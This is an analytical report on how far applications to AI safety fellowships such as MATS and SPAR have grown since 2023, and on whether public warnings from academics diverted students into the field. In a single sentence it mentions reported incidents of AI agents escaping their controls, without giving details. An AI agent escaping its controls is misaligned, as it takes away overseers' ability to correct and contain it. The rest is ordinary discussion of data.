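# Student and early-career demand for AI safety research after 2023

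## What student demand means and how it can be counted

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Since 2023, many more students and recent graduates have applied to train or work in the field. Much of the evidence for this rise comes from fellowships, which are programs, usually two to four months long, where newcomers do research under a mentor. The best known is MATS, a full-time funded fellowship in Berkeley and London that has taken open applications since summer 2022.

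One claim about student demand for AI safety research is that it has grown by a given amount, such as fivefold in three years (the growth claim). Another is that public warnings from prominent academics, especially Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, drew in students who would otherwise have gone into mainstream machine learning, meaning research that aims to understand AI systems or make them more capable (the diversion claim). Both claims depend on how "demand" is defined, which in turn depends on how "AI safety" is defined.

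### What counts as AI safety research

The field has several branches. Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network to work out how it turns an input into an output. Evaluators test whether a system can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a chemical weapon. Technical governance covers the engineering side of AI rules, such as how an inspector could check what a company has trained.

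Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also show that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, which they think is a mistake. The choice of definition changes how many students are counted. A student who audits hiring software for racial bias does AI safety research on the broad definition but is not an obvious fit for an alignment fellowship, so fellowship figures will mostly miss students like this. A PhD applicant who writes "AI safety" on a form could mean either sense of the term.

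Safety research differs from mainstream machine learning more in aim than in technique. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that for most of a career begun in 1986, the goal was purely scientific, to understand the principles of intelligence and build machines based on them. Bengio thought it good that some people studied safety, but kept trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning. After Bengio's goal changed in 2023, the same mathematics and programming skills could still be used.

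Some methods belong to both fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, among the techniques for reducing harm, but AI companies also use it to make chatbots good enough to sell. So you often can't tell from a thesis title which field a student has joined, which will make diversions harder to count.

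### How a student gets in

Students often start with a university group or a short course, such as those on AGI strategy and AI governance from the training organization BlueDot. They can then join a part-time program like SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which the nonprofit Kairos runs remotely, followed by a full-time fellowship. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, describes many of these fellowships, including LASR Labs in London, which runs for 13 weeks and pays £15,000; ERA in Cambridge, which runs for 10 weeks; and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, which lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. Students can also go straight into a PhD under a supervisor who works on safety, or into a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute.

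The forum post *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* treats a full-time research job as the goal and the programs as a way to gain skills, credentials and contacts that help people get one. In practice, people skip or repeat programs, and some stay in one for a long time. According to *Applying to MATS*, about 75% of fellows continue from the 12-week research phase into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

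These routes require very different commitments. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* objected to grouping SPAR with ERA, and sorted the programs into part-time unpaid ones, competitive full-time paid ones, and an elite tier above those. I think this distinction should worry anyone who adds up applications across programs, because the total counts an application for a few hours a week of remote work the same as one for a position that someone would leave a job to take. Some applicants are also not students. cleverhack notes that several programs are specifically for career-changers and that most of them require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, so a count of "student demand" taken from such a program includes working software engineers. Fellowship counts also miss people. MATS points readers to grants for independent research and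 to Effective Thesis, a service that helps students find a thesis topic and a mentor, and someone who takes either path may never fill in a fellowship form.

### Five quantities that go by the name of demand

Interest is the loosest measure of demand, covering people who attend a talk, join a mailing list or leave their details. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from GovAI, which runs AI governance fellowships, links to a form for expressing interest that is separate from any application. cleverhack recommends filling in such forms as the most valuable thing to do when no program is open. The forms take only minutes to fill in, so a long list of names is weak evidence that anyone on it would move to Berkeley for a program.

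Applications are the forms a program receives. One person can send many, and each one after the first takes little extra work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that one applicant spent 22 hours on MATS alone: 4 on the general form, 13 on material for particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. It advises taking care over the general form, because most fellowships ask similar questions and polished answers can be reused with little change.

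Distinct applicants are the individual people who apply, however many applications each submits. For one program in one round, this number is the applicant pool, which the program can count by removing duplicates. Counting distinct applicants across programs requires matching names between organizations. Some applicant data is already shared. The commenter who proposed the three tiers had ticked every box allowing it and had received invitations to apply for roles as a result. Those invitations add a small complication, since they produce applications for roles that the applicant did not go looking for.

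Qualified applicants are the people a program would accept if it had room. Each program sets its own standard, and a mentor in interpretability and a mentor in policy will not agree on who meets it. The applicant pool can double with little change in the number of qualified applicants if most of the new people are unlikely to meet the standard. The number of qualified applicants can also grow faster than the pool if earlier applicants come back a year later with better skills.

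The number of places programs offer depends on money, mentors and desks. MATS decided to expand capacity by moving to three fellowships a year, and added its first autumn cohort in 2026. The extra round adds places and also lets rejected applicants apply again within the same year, so the yearly total of applications rises even if no new people apply.

The acceptance rate mixes several of these together:

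acceptance rate = places ÷ (distinct applicants × applications per person)

In an invented example, two fellowships start with 100 places between them, and the same 1,000 people apply every year. In the first year, each person applies to one fellowship. In the second year, the application forms have become so similar that everyone applies to both. In the third year, a donor pays for another 100 places. Every place is filled each year, and nobody takes two.

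| Year | Distinct applicants | Applications per person | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

In year 2, both fellowships can truthfully announce that applications have doubled and acceptance rates have halved, but each person's overall chance of getting a place is still one in ten. In year 3, the field trains twice as many people as before, although demand has stayed the same throughout.

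An acceptance rate depends on the number of places as well as the number of applicants. A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, as relayed by cleverhack, gives rates of roughly 3–10% for the selective full-time programs, about 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The Anthropic program received more than 2,000 applications, which implies a little over 30 places. If Anthropic had funded twice as many places, the rate would have been about 3.2% with the same applicants.

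### The public stances, with dates

The diversion claim concerns open statements by well-known academics on whether advanced AI is a grave risk. The main ones are these:

- March 2023: Bengio joined other computer scientists and technology executives in calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as Fortune recounted that May.
- 1 May 2023: Hinton announced a departure from Google, in order to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), Hinton had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did.
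- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out.
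- June 2023: Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as reported by Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.
- August 2023: Bengio published the essay on changing course. It cut the estimated wait for human-level AI from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.
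- Autumn 2023: Andrew Ng, a Stanford adjunct professor who co-founded Google Brain and the course platform Coursera, accused large technology companies of using the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring on strict regulation, according to Business Insider (2023).
- October 2024: Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics after more than a year of public warnings, which Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, described.
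- June 2025: Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design. In the announcement from LawZero (2025), Bengio called it the result of a scientific direction taken up in 2023.

The two camps have mostly kept their views. Interviewed for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun still had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents of AI agents escaping their controls. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng, on stage with Hinton in August 2026, objected to the story of AI as a separate species that could take over the world. Bengio's view has changed a little. He felt "desperate" three years earlier but now sees a path to a technical fix, according to his interview with Fortune (2026).

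So students in 2023 heard famous professors on both sides. If such people sway career choices, LeCun and Ng presumably swayed some students the other way. Researchers also disagreed about which harms matter. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained to the Associated Press, in the story Fortune carried, that Hinton was skipping over present discrimination to worry about more distant harms. A student she persuaded might well choose research on bias, which counts as AI safety only under the broad definition.

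The Statement is hard to use as evidence of academics' influence in particular. The press release put "Top AI Scientists" in its headline, but *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) presented the same document, with more than 350 signatures, as a warning from the people building the technology, so a student moved by it may have noticed Sam Altman's name before Hinton's.

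### Why more applications do not establish diversion

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The pause letter also came out in March, and Hinton's departure and the Statement followed in May. Because these events were so close together, comparing applications before and after the middle of 2023 captures their combined effect.

The professors and the students may also have reacted to the same progress in AI. Bengio said he first looked for ChatGPT's failures, grew more and more impressed within a month or two, and then saw clear progress in reasoning with GPT-4. His worry grew over that winter and spring. A computer science student with a ChatGPT account could have gone through much the same change without reading anything by Bengio. In that case, warnings and applications would rise together even if the warnings had no effect on anyone.

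The programs were also recruiting. The Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement, also produces educational resources to encourage newcomers to join the field, according to its *Field Building Projects* page. Someone who arrived through those resources in late 2023 might credit the Statement, the resources, or both.

Newcomers to AI safety were diverted from mainstream machine learning only if they would otherwise have gone into it, and many may not have. GovAI's 2026 winter fellows came from a variety of professions and academic disciplines. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and a critic of talk about superintelligence, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at Silicon Valley's AI companies come from philosophy and the humanities and are not really engineers. Jordan meant this as a criticism, and it is his impression of company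 staff, not a survey of applicants. But a philosophy graduate who joins an AI safety program has probably not left machine learning to do so.

Suppose a program's applicant pool grows by 600 people, a third of them came because of a professor's warning, and a quarter of that third had been headed for mainstream machine learning. The warnings then diverted 50 of the 600 from that field. Finding the real fractions requires asking applicants why they applied and what they would have done instead, preferably before they learn whether they got in.

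## Applications to MATS, 2022 to 2026

MATS has the longest public run of application counts of any AI safety fellowship, so it is a good test of the growth claim. The number of people applying for the summer program rose nearly fivefold, from 461 in 2023 to 2,210 in 2026. But MATS changed how people apply during those years. After allowing for that, the rise looks more like threefold, with little or none of it after the spring of 2025.

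### The counts, round by round

MATS began in late 2021 with a pilot for about five people, all nominated from an online AI safety course. One of them was Ryan Kidd, who co-directed MATS from 2022 and became its chief executive in 2026. He described the pilot in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The first open round, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Kidd has put that round's acceptance rate at 33%, which implies roughly 94 applicants.

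The table compares each round with the same season a year earlier. It leaves out the winter of 2022–23, for want of a count.

| Cohort | Round | Applicants | Change on a year earlier | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Summer 2022 | about 94 | – | 31 |
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | 461 | ×4.9 | 60 |
| 5.0 | Winter 2023–24 | 429 | – | 63 |
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 | ×2.6 | – |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 | ×2.0 | – |
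| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | ×1.2 | 98 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | 1,296 | ×1.5 | – |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 | ×1.5 | about 120 |

The 2023 counts come from MATS's retrospectives on those rounds, including the one for winter 2023–24. The counts from summer 2024 onwards come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one page of MATS's larger analysis of fellow selection (2026). The larger analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and lists no author. Parts of it read as if an AI coding assistant wrote them, with notes on a fixed software bug and on a data problem "saved to project memory".

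Its written conclusions sometimes contradict its numbers, so the tables deserve more trust than the text. One headline finding is that application features explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, but the values listed under it go up to 34%. Another page describes Policy & Strategy as the second-biggest research track, but its table lists 687 applicants for Theory and 445 for Policy & Strategy.

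The one outside check on the counts is *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd's slides about the summer 2024 cohort, which give 1,221 applications for that cohort, 3% more than the analysis. Summer 2025 had the most duplicate applications of any round, with 24, so within a single round the number of applications is very nearly the number of people.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a separate selection process within MATS. For summer 2026, Nanda's applicants had to apply by 23 December, almost four weeks before everyone else, and about 32 of them went on to a five-week online trial (DMANET, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, 2025). The analysis still counts these applicants in its totals for the whole pool.

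### How fast the numbers grew

Each winter round drew fewer applicants than the summer round before it, by 7% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. Comparing a summer round with an earlier winter round therefore exaggerates growth. The analysis does this when it compares the summer 2026 pool with the winter 2024–25 pool, the smallest of its five pools.

Kidd has given two growth rates. In September 2025, Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, put the rise in applications at 70% a year. By the January 2026 interview the figure was 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, "depending upon how you slice it". The table bears this out, and the starting year matters most:

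- From summer 2023 to summer 2026, applications grew 1.69 times a year.
- From winter 2023–24 to winter 2026, they grew 1.74 times a year.
- From summer 2024 to summer 2026, they grew 1.37 times a year.

The largest jump in applicants before 2026 came between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024, when the number rose from 429 to 1,184. This was some time after the best-known public warnings. The Statement on AI Risk was published only six days before training for the summer 2023 cohort started on 5 June, so hardly anyone can have applied to that cohort because of it. The next round opened in October 2023 and drew 429 applicants, slightly fewer than the summer round. Interest may still have risen modestly, since winter rounds are usually smaller and MATS had just cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, but the figures don't suggest a rush.

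The last step in the table also covers less than "a year". Applications for summer 2025 closed on 18 April 2025, and those for summer 2026 closed nine months later, on 18 January 2026. If interest had grown steadily, a rise of 1.52 times over nine months would be equivalent to about 1.75 times over twelve, but this calculation doesn't establish that such a rise occurred.

### Whether the rounds count the same thing

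Applying to MATS took a lot of work at first. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran the program in 2022, asked every applicant in the summer round for written answers to questions from particular mentors (SERI, 2022). MATS (2022) warned applicants for the following winter that the questions could be quite hard. Mentors still screened applicants with demanding questions and tasks in 2023.

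By summer 2024, the MATS application had two steps. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024) describes a quick form asking for a résumé and some background, followed weeks later by an invitation to answer mentors' questions. Its writer answered questions for 13 mentors and logged 31 hours on the whole process, including an unusually large number of interviews. MATS (2025) described the same two steps for summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) shortened the general form so that most people could finish it in one to two hours.

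An "applicant" could therefore be anyone who sent in the first form, or only someone who went on to finish the mentor applications. For summer 2025 Kidd has given an acceptance rate for each: 4.3% of first-stage applicants, and about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS had 98 fellows that summer, so the two rates imply two quite different pools:

98 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2,280 people who sent in the first form

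98 ÷ 0.07 = 1,400 people who finished every stage

The analysis lists 1,454 applicants for that round. Dividing 98 by 1,454 gives 6.7%, which rounds to Kidd's 7% and is within the podcast's range of 6.5% to 7%. The 1,454 are therefore almost certainly people who finished the application.

The 2026 figure counts people who started an application. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* begins with 2,203 people, the 2,210 minus seven duplicates. Of these, 212 failed the first screen, and another 1,187 got no further than the second stage, which came before they could apply to a mentor. None of those 1,399 people could have finished an application in the 2025 sense.

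The last row of the table therefore compares finishers in 2025 with starters in 2026. The number of starters fell from about 2,280 to 2,210, a 3% difference that is too small to distinguish from rounding in Kidd's percentages. The 2025 estimate could also be too low. If Kidd's rates were based on offers and some people declined theirs, MATS made more than 98 offers and had more than 2,280 starters.

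Applications may still have grown between the two summers if Kidd's first-stage total includes forms that people opened but never sent. Kidd's mention on the podcast of people "who applied in our initial intake form" is evidence against this, but weak evidence, because the remark was offhand. MATS could settle the question by publishing the number of first-stage forms it received for summer 2025. Until then, the better reading is that applications did not grow, because that explains why three separate figures (the 98 fellows, the 7% and the 1,454) agree so closely.

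The result is also slightly surprising because MATS had shortened its application form and started to promote itself more, both of which should have brought in more applicants. For summer 2023, MATS had advertised through Twitter, student groups and the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. But in January 2026 Kidd said that MATS had only just begun marketing, and mentioned sponsoring several podcasts and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. However, the two deadlines were only nine months apart, and a winter round between them took some of the most likely candidates.

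For summer 2024, Kidd's figure of 1,221 and the analysis's 1,184 are so close that they probably count the same application stage, but it isn't clear which. If both count finishers, the number of finishers grew by a factor of 1.2 by summer 2025. If both count first forms, the number of first forms grew by a factor of almost 1.9 in that year. In either case, there was almost no growth between the last two summers.

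Correcting for this lowers the growth estimate. In 2025, about 64% of the people who submitted the first form completed the rest of the application. If the same share of 2026 applicants had done so, about 1,410 people would have completed an application of the older, harder kind. That is 3.1 times the 461 who did so in 2023, or growth of 1.45 times a year. Kidd's range of 1.4 to 1.7 includes both the corrected estimate, near the bottom, and the uncorrected one, at the top.

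The correction relies on one completion rate from one year, so the 1,410 could easily be off by a couple of hundred. It would have to be off by about 800 to restore the fivefold figure.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS first reviewed applications centrally in the summer 2026 round. Before that, each research stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda) reviewed its own applications, apart from some central review the previous winter. The new process had three stages.

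Applicants first described their background and motivation and picked one or more of five research tracks. A large language model then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which removed about a tenth of the pool and left 1,991 people.

At the second stage, a language model scored each applicant's materials against set criteria. For the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Applicants whose experience was far from the streams they were interested in kept only 60% of their research score. This stage eliminated about 60% of the remaining applicants, and 804 advanced.

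Those 804 then chose streams to apply to. The streams invited 519 of them to a work test or an interview, and 189 appeared on at least one stream's ranked list of people it wanted. MATS made offers to 126 of these 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
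| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 189 are the closest MATS has to a count of qualified applicants. By that count, there were three qualified people for every two places, compared with 17 applicants per place in the headline figures. The count is a minimum, because MATS designed the second stage to shrink the pool to a size that mentors could read, and some of the 1,187 people it removed might have impressed a mentor. The scoring is also rough. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that MATS has used for several cohorts, helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them.

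Adding up applications by track would overstate the number of applicants, because people could choose several tracks. The five tracks received 3,465 applications from 2,203 people, or about 1.6 each. People could also apply to more than one stream. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to nine streams for the autumn 2026 cohort and getting into one, after rejections from two other fellowships.

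### People who had applied before

About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS in an earlier round, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The other 1,633 were first-time applicants, and a claim about newcomers to the field should start from that number. Applicants could only answer yes or no to whether they had applied before, so the form doesn't show how many times each person had applied.

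Some people will inevitably apply more than once, and repeat applications should increase over time. The earlier rounds in the table drew about 5,800 applications, nearly all unsuccessful, and every round adds more people who could try again. Repeat applicants can therefore account for part of a rise in the total. How much they contributed to MATS's growth is unknown, because their share of applicants is available only for summer 2026.

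Among returning applicants, 15.2% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The 95% confidence intervals, 12.5% to 18.4% and 5.2% to 7.5%, are well apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Returning applicants may have spent the time between attempts learning and doing research. Those who came close the first time may have been more willing to try again, while weaker candidates gave up. People may also write a better application once they have seen the form.

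The analysis attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages because the gap narrows among people who reached the third stage, to 25.9% against 14.6%. The ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage points, so mentors still favored the returners. The comparison is also somewhat unreliable because it is labeled as covering the empirical track and includes 791 people, while the stage-by-stage count has only 638 people from that track at the third stage.

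A measure of demand should not simply subtract returning applicants as repeats, because they made up a quarter of the pool but 46% (86 of 188) of the ranked people whose history is known.

### Students, degrees and missing data

The MATS counts include people who are not students. Of the fellows in winter 2023–24, 48% were studying for a degree. Kidd reported in January 2026 that the median fellow was 27, about 20% of fellows did not yet have a bachelor's degree, and about 15% had a PhD. According to the analysis, the share of all applicants enrolled in a course of study was fairly stable across the cohorts where MATS recorded it. If that is right, student applications have grown at about the same pace as total applications.

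In the analysis's table, the bachelor's share of applicants fell from 44% to 35% between summer 2024 and winter 2026, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. These changes span most of the period and contradict the analysis's summary, which describes a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials, with the bachelor's share growing and the doctoral share shrinking.

In summer 2026 the doctoral share drops to 8%. But the four shares for that round add up to 75%, compared with about 100% in earlier rounds. The table leaves out applicants with no recorded education level, so they probably make up the missing quarter, perhaps because MATS changed the question when it changed the form. If most of them had doctorates, the doctoral share would be around 30% and would not have dropped. The 2026 figures therefore can't show whether applicants are becoming less experienced.

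The gender data are also incomplete. The counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* imply that MATS knew the gender of about 62% of applicants for summer 2026 and 54% of those for the previous winter. Among applicants whose gender was known, the share of women rose from 24% in winter 2024–25 to 31% in summer 2026.

### More places, and a third round each year

MATS grew from 60 fellows in summer 2023 to about 120 in summer 2026, while applications rose three- to fivefold. Money has been one of the limits on places. Both the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts were smaller than mentors wanted because MATS lacked funding, and cutting the stipend that winter let it take about 18 more people than it otherwise could have.

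MATS's acceptance rate among applicants who had answered mentors' questions fell from 33% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and about 7% in 2025. People usually cite 4.3% for 2025, but that is a share of first-stage applicants, so comparing it with the earlier figures exaggerates the fall. The trend may have turned since then. MATS made offers to 5.7% of first-stage applicants in summer 2026, up from 4.3% the summer before, which would be expected if it added places while the pool stayed the same size.

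Adding mentors may also create applications. Many people apply to work with a particular researcher or on a particular problem, and may not apply if no listed mentor suits them. MATS had 15 mentors in summer 2023 (31 applicants per mentor), about 40 in summer 2024 (30), 57 in summer 2025 (26) and about 100 in summer 2026 (22). Applications have roughly followed the size of the program, though the number per mentor has fallen, even with the easier count in 2026. These figures can't show whether adding mentors increased applications, since more applicants also give funders and mentors a reason to expand.

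For the new autumn round, MATS (2026) kept the application form to one or two hours and added two tracks, one in biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations or build the field. The deadline was 7 June, about two months after the last summer decisions, so applicants rejected for summer could soon reapply.

The selection analysis, written before that deadline, forecast that the autumn pool would be at least as big as the summer one. If it was, the two rounds drew more than 4,400 applications, compared with 2,750 for the summer 2025 and winter 2026 rounds together. That 60% growth could have occurred without any increase in the number of people who wanted to join MATS.

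## Applications to other research programs and how many people they represent

First-stage applications to MATS hardly grew between the spring of 2025 and January 2026. Over the next seven months, applications to SPAR, a part-time remote program, rose from 2,400 to 6,000. No other AI safety fellowship seems to have reported a jump of that size, but few of them publish applicant counts. Many people apply to several programs, so the combined counts exceed the number of people who applied.

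### SPAR's last four rounds

Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, gave both figures in a post that put the two rounds six months apart. The earlier round closed on 14 January 2026. The day before, Kairos reminded people that it was probably the only round until fall, so the 2,400 figure is almost certainly for that round. Jacob Brinton's *Lateral Workshop applications* lists 18 August as the deadline for the later round.

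SPAR was in its fifth iteration when Kairos took it over (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024, *Introducing Kairos*). Kairos doesn't appear to have published application counts for the two rounds it ran in 2025. yeedrag, the applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS, put SPAR's acceptance rate for fall 2025 at around 18%. That is hearsay, but it fits the rates in SPAR's *Advice for applying*: 13% for people who applied to one or two projects that fall, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. Kairos' *Founding Generalist*, a job ad from late 2025, says SPAR has more than 300 participants. Dividing 300 by 0.18 gives a rough estimate of about 1,700 applicants.

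In the same ad, Kairos says that applications had doubled in every round it had run, which would mean about 850 in spring 2025. Kairos wrote in an earlier job ad that SPAR had room for a little over 150 people in that round, so the acceptance rate would again be about 18%.

| Round | Deadline | Projects | Places | Applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 8 January 2025 | 46 | over 150 | about 850 (estimate) | about 18% |
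| Fall 2025 | 20 August 2025 | over 80 | over 300 | about 1,700 (estimate) | about 18% |
| Spring 2026 | 14 January 2026 | over 130 | over 400 | 2,400 | about 17% |
| Fall 2026 | 18 August 2026 | – | well over 500 | 6,000 | 8–10% |

The 400 places for spring 2026 come from a job board's copy of another ad, Kairos' *Generalist (Talent Ops)*, and the last row uses the number of people Kairos expected to accept. If the estimates are about right, places and applications grew together for three rounds. Then applications rose 2.5 times while places rose by perhaps a quarter or a half. Extra places alone don't explain the jump well, though a longer list of projects may still have attracted some people. Applications grew about 3.5 times from August to August, a comparison that avoids seasonal differences.

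An "application" to SPAR could mean a person or a request to join one project, but it very probably means a person. If the 2,400 applications were project requests, and each person made just two, 1,200 people were competing for over 400 places and at least a third got in. In the previous round, only people who applied to six or more projects had an acceptance rate that high. Kairos is also unlikely to have switched to counting project requests in August. If the 2,400 people in January applied to three projects each, they made about 7,200 requests, which is already more than the August figure.

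These people were not all students, and not all of them wanted to do AI safety research. SPAR accepts undergraduates, PhD candidates and working professionals, who participate for 5 to 20 hours a week and don't need research experience. It added biosecurity projects for the first time for spring 2026. Without a breakdown by occupation and project, it is impossible to tell how many of the 6,000 were students interested in AI safety research.

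### Programs that publish less

Kairos has given one other count, for the Generator Residency, a three-month program in Berkeley that it runs with the research center Constellation. The residency trains people for work other than research, such as running programs and founding organizations. Applications closed on 27 April 2026, according to its announcement. When a commenter mentioned a rumor of 6,000 applications, Kairos replied that there were 1,500. The rumored figure happens to match SPAR's later count, so the two are easy to confuse. Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* introduces the 27 people admitted, about 1.8% of applicants. This was the first cohort, so there is no earlier count to compare with the 1,500.

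The Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, drew over 700 applications for its first cohort. Because there was no earlier cohort to compare it with, that number can't show growth, and by design it includes few students.

Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, says its acceptance rate is typically around 3% and its summer 2026 cohort is about 25 people. Those figures imply about 830 applicants, or 700 to 1,000 allowing for rounding in the 3%. In a reply to Pivotal's *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, a commenter guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed about the same for two years because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, so if its acceptance rate stayed constant, its applications also grew about 2.5-fold.

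The number of places in a program is not a reliable substitute for the number of applicants. The two stayed roughly in proportion at SPAR up to January 2026, but the acceptance rate at MATS fell by about half between 2023 and 2025.

The other well-known programs are less informative:

- Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, but gives no number of applicants. It accepts applications all year round, so even a total would be hard to compare with a round of MATS. The figure of more than 2,000 applications mentioned earlier is secondhand.
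- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists 28 people in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, without saying how many applied. Ten of them are senior fellows, including a retired Army officer and a serving Marine Corps pilot, so even a count of applicants would be a weak guide to student demand.
- BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) explains why it rejected people from its June 2024 course, in percentages only.
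- ERA, GovAI and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship don't appear to have published applicant counts for their recent rounds. yeedrag had heard that about 1% of ERA's applicants received an offer.

According to the Generator Residency announcement, there are about 20 AI safety research fellowships, including MATS and SPAR, and together they are expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. For most of these programs, outsiders can't tell whether applications doubled or stayed flat. The programs that announce their numbers may also be the ones whose numbers went up, since an organization has little reason to publicize a flat year.

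### One applicant, seven programs

yeedrag's record of applying to fellowships shows how quickly one person can enter many different counts. The hours for the first application cover the general form and, for SPAR, the essays for particular projects.

| Program | Hours on first application | Hours in total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 8 | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 4 | 22 | No offer |
| CHAI | 1 | 3 | Waiting |
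| MARS | 1 | 4 | No offer |
| Astra | 3 | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 2 | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 2 | 4 | Withdrew before the last interview |

CHAI is an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and MARS is a part-time program that begins with two weeks in Cambridge. The total is about 61 hours because MATS and Astra accepted the same two-hour coding test. The two programs also shared references.

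Most of that time went on later rounds and on questions from particular mentors. Once the SPAR and MATS forms were done, the first forms for the other five programs took only nine hours altogether, enough for one person to be counted as an applicant five more times. Applicant counts should therefore overlap more among programs that count first forms, as MATS did in 2026, than among programs that count only people who finish the application.

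One applicant can also receive several offers, so adding up offers would overstate the number of people entering the field. yeedrag received three and could hardly have taken up both full-time ones at once.

In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, another applicant describes applying to all seven open fellowships before being accepted by MATS. Deadlines often fell on the same weekend. A week was enough time for one program's second round but not for several, and the applicant suspected that strong candidates would drop the less prestigious program when two clashed. Clustered deadlines therefore somewhat limit the overlap between applicant pools, mainly in the later rounds.

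Seven applications per person is unlikely to be the average, because people who write public guides to applying have probably applied more than most. Someone who sent a single application to SPAR has little to write a guide about, and there may be thousands of such people.

Data on admitted participants show that many take part in more than one program. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* followed 647 fellowship alumni and found that 139 (21.5%) had done another fellowship. Thirteen had gone directly between MATS and SPAR. Among the larger programs, the rate was highest at Talos, a European policy fellowship (32%), and ERA (30%). At least four of IAPS's 28 fellows for 2026 had also done another program, including two who had done MATS.

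But these are fellowships that people completed one after another. The alumni data counts someone accepted by two programs for the same summer only once, and omits anyone rejected by both. The share of applicants who apply to more than one program could be much higher than 21.5%, but the alumni data isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

### How many people applied to MATS or SPAR in January 2026

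SPAR's deadline in January 2026 was four days before the main one at MATS. MATS had 2,203 applicants and SPAR about 2,400. The number of people who applied to at least one of the two is:

people = 2,203 + 2,400 − people who applied to both

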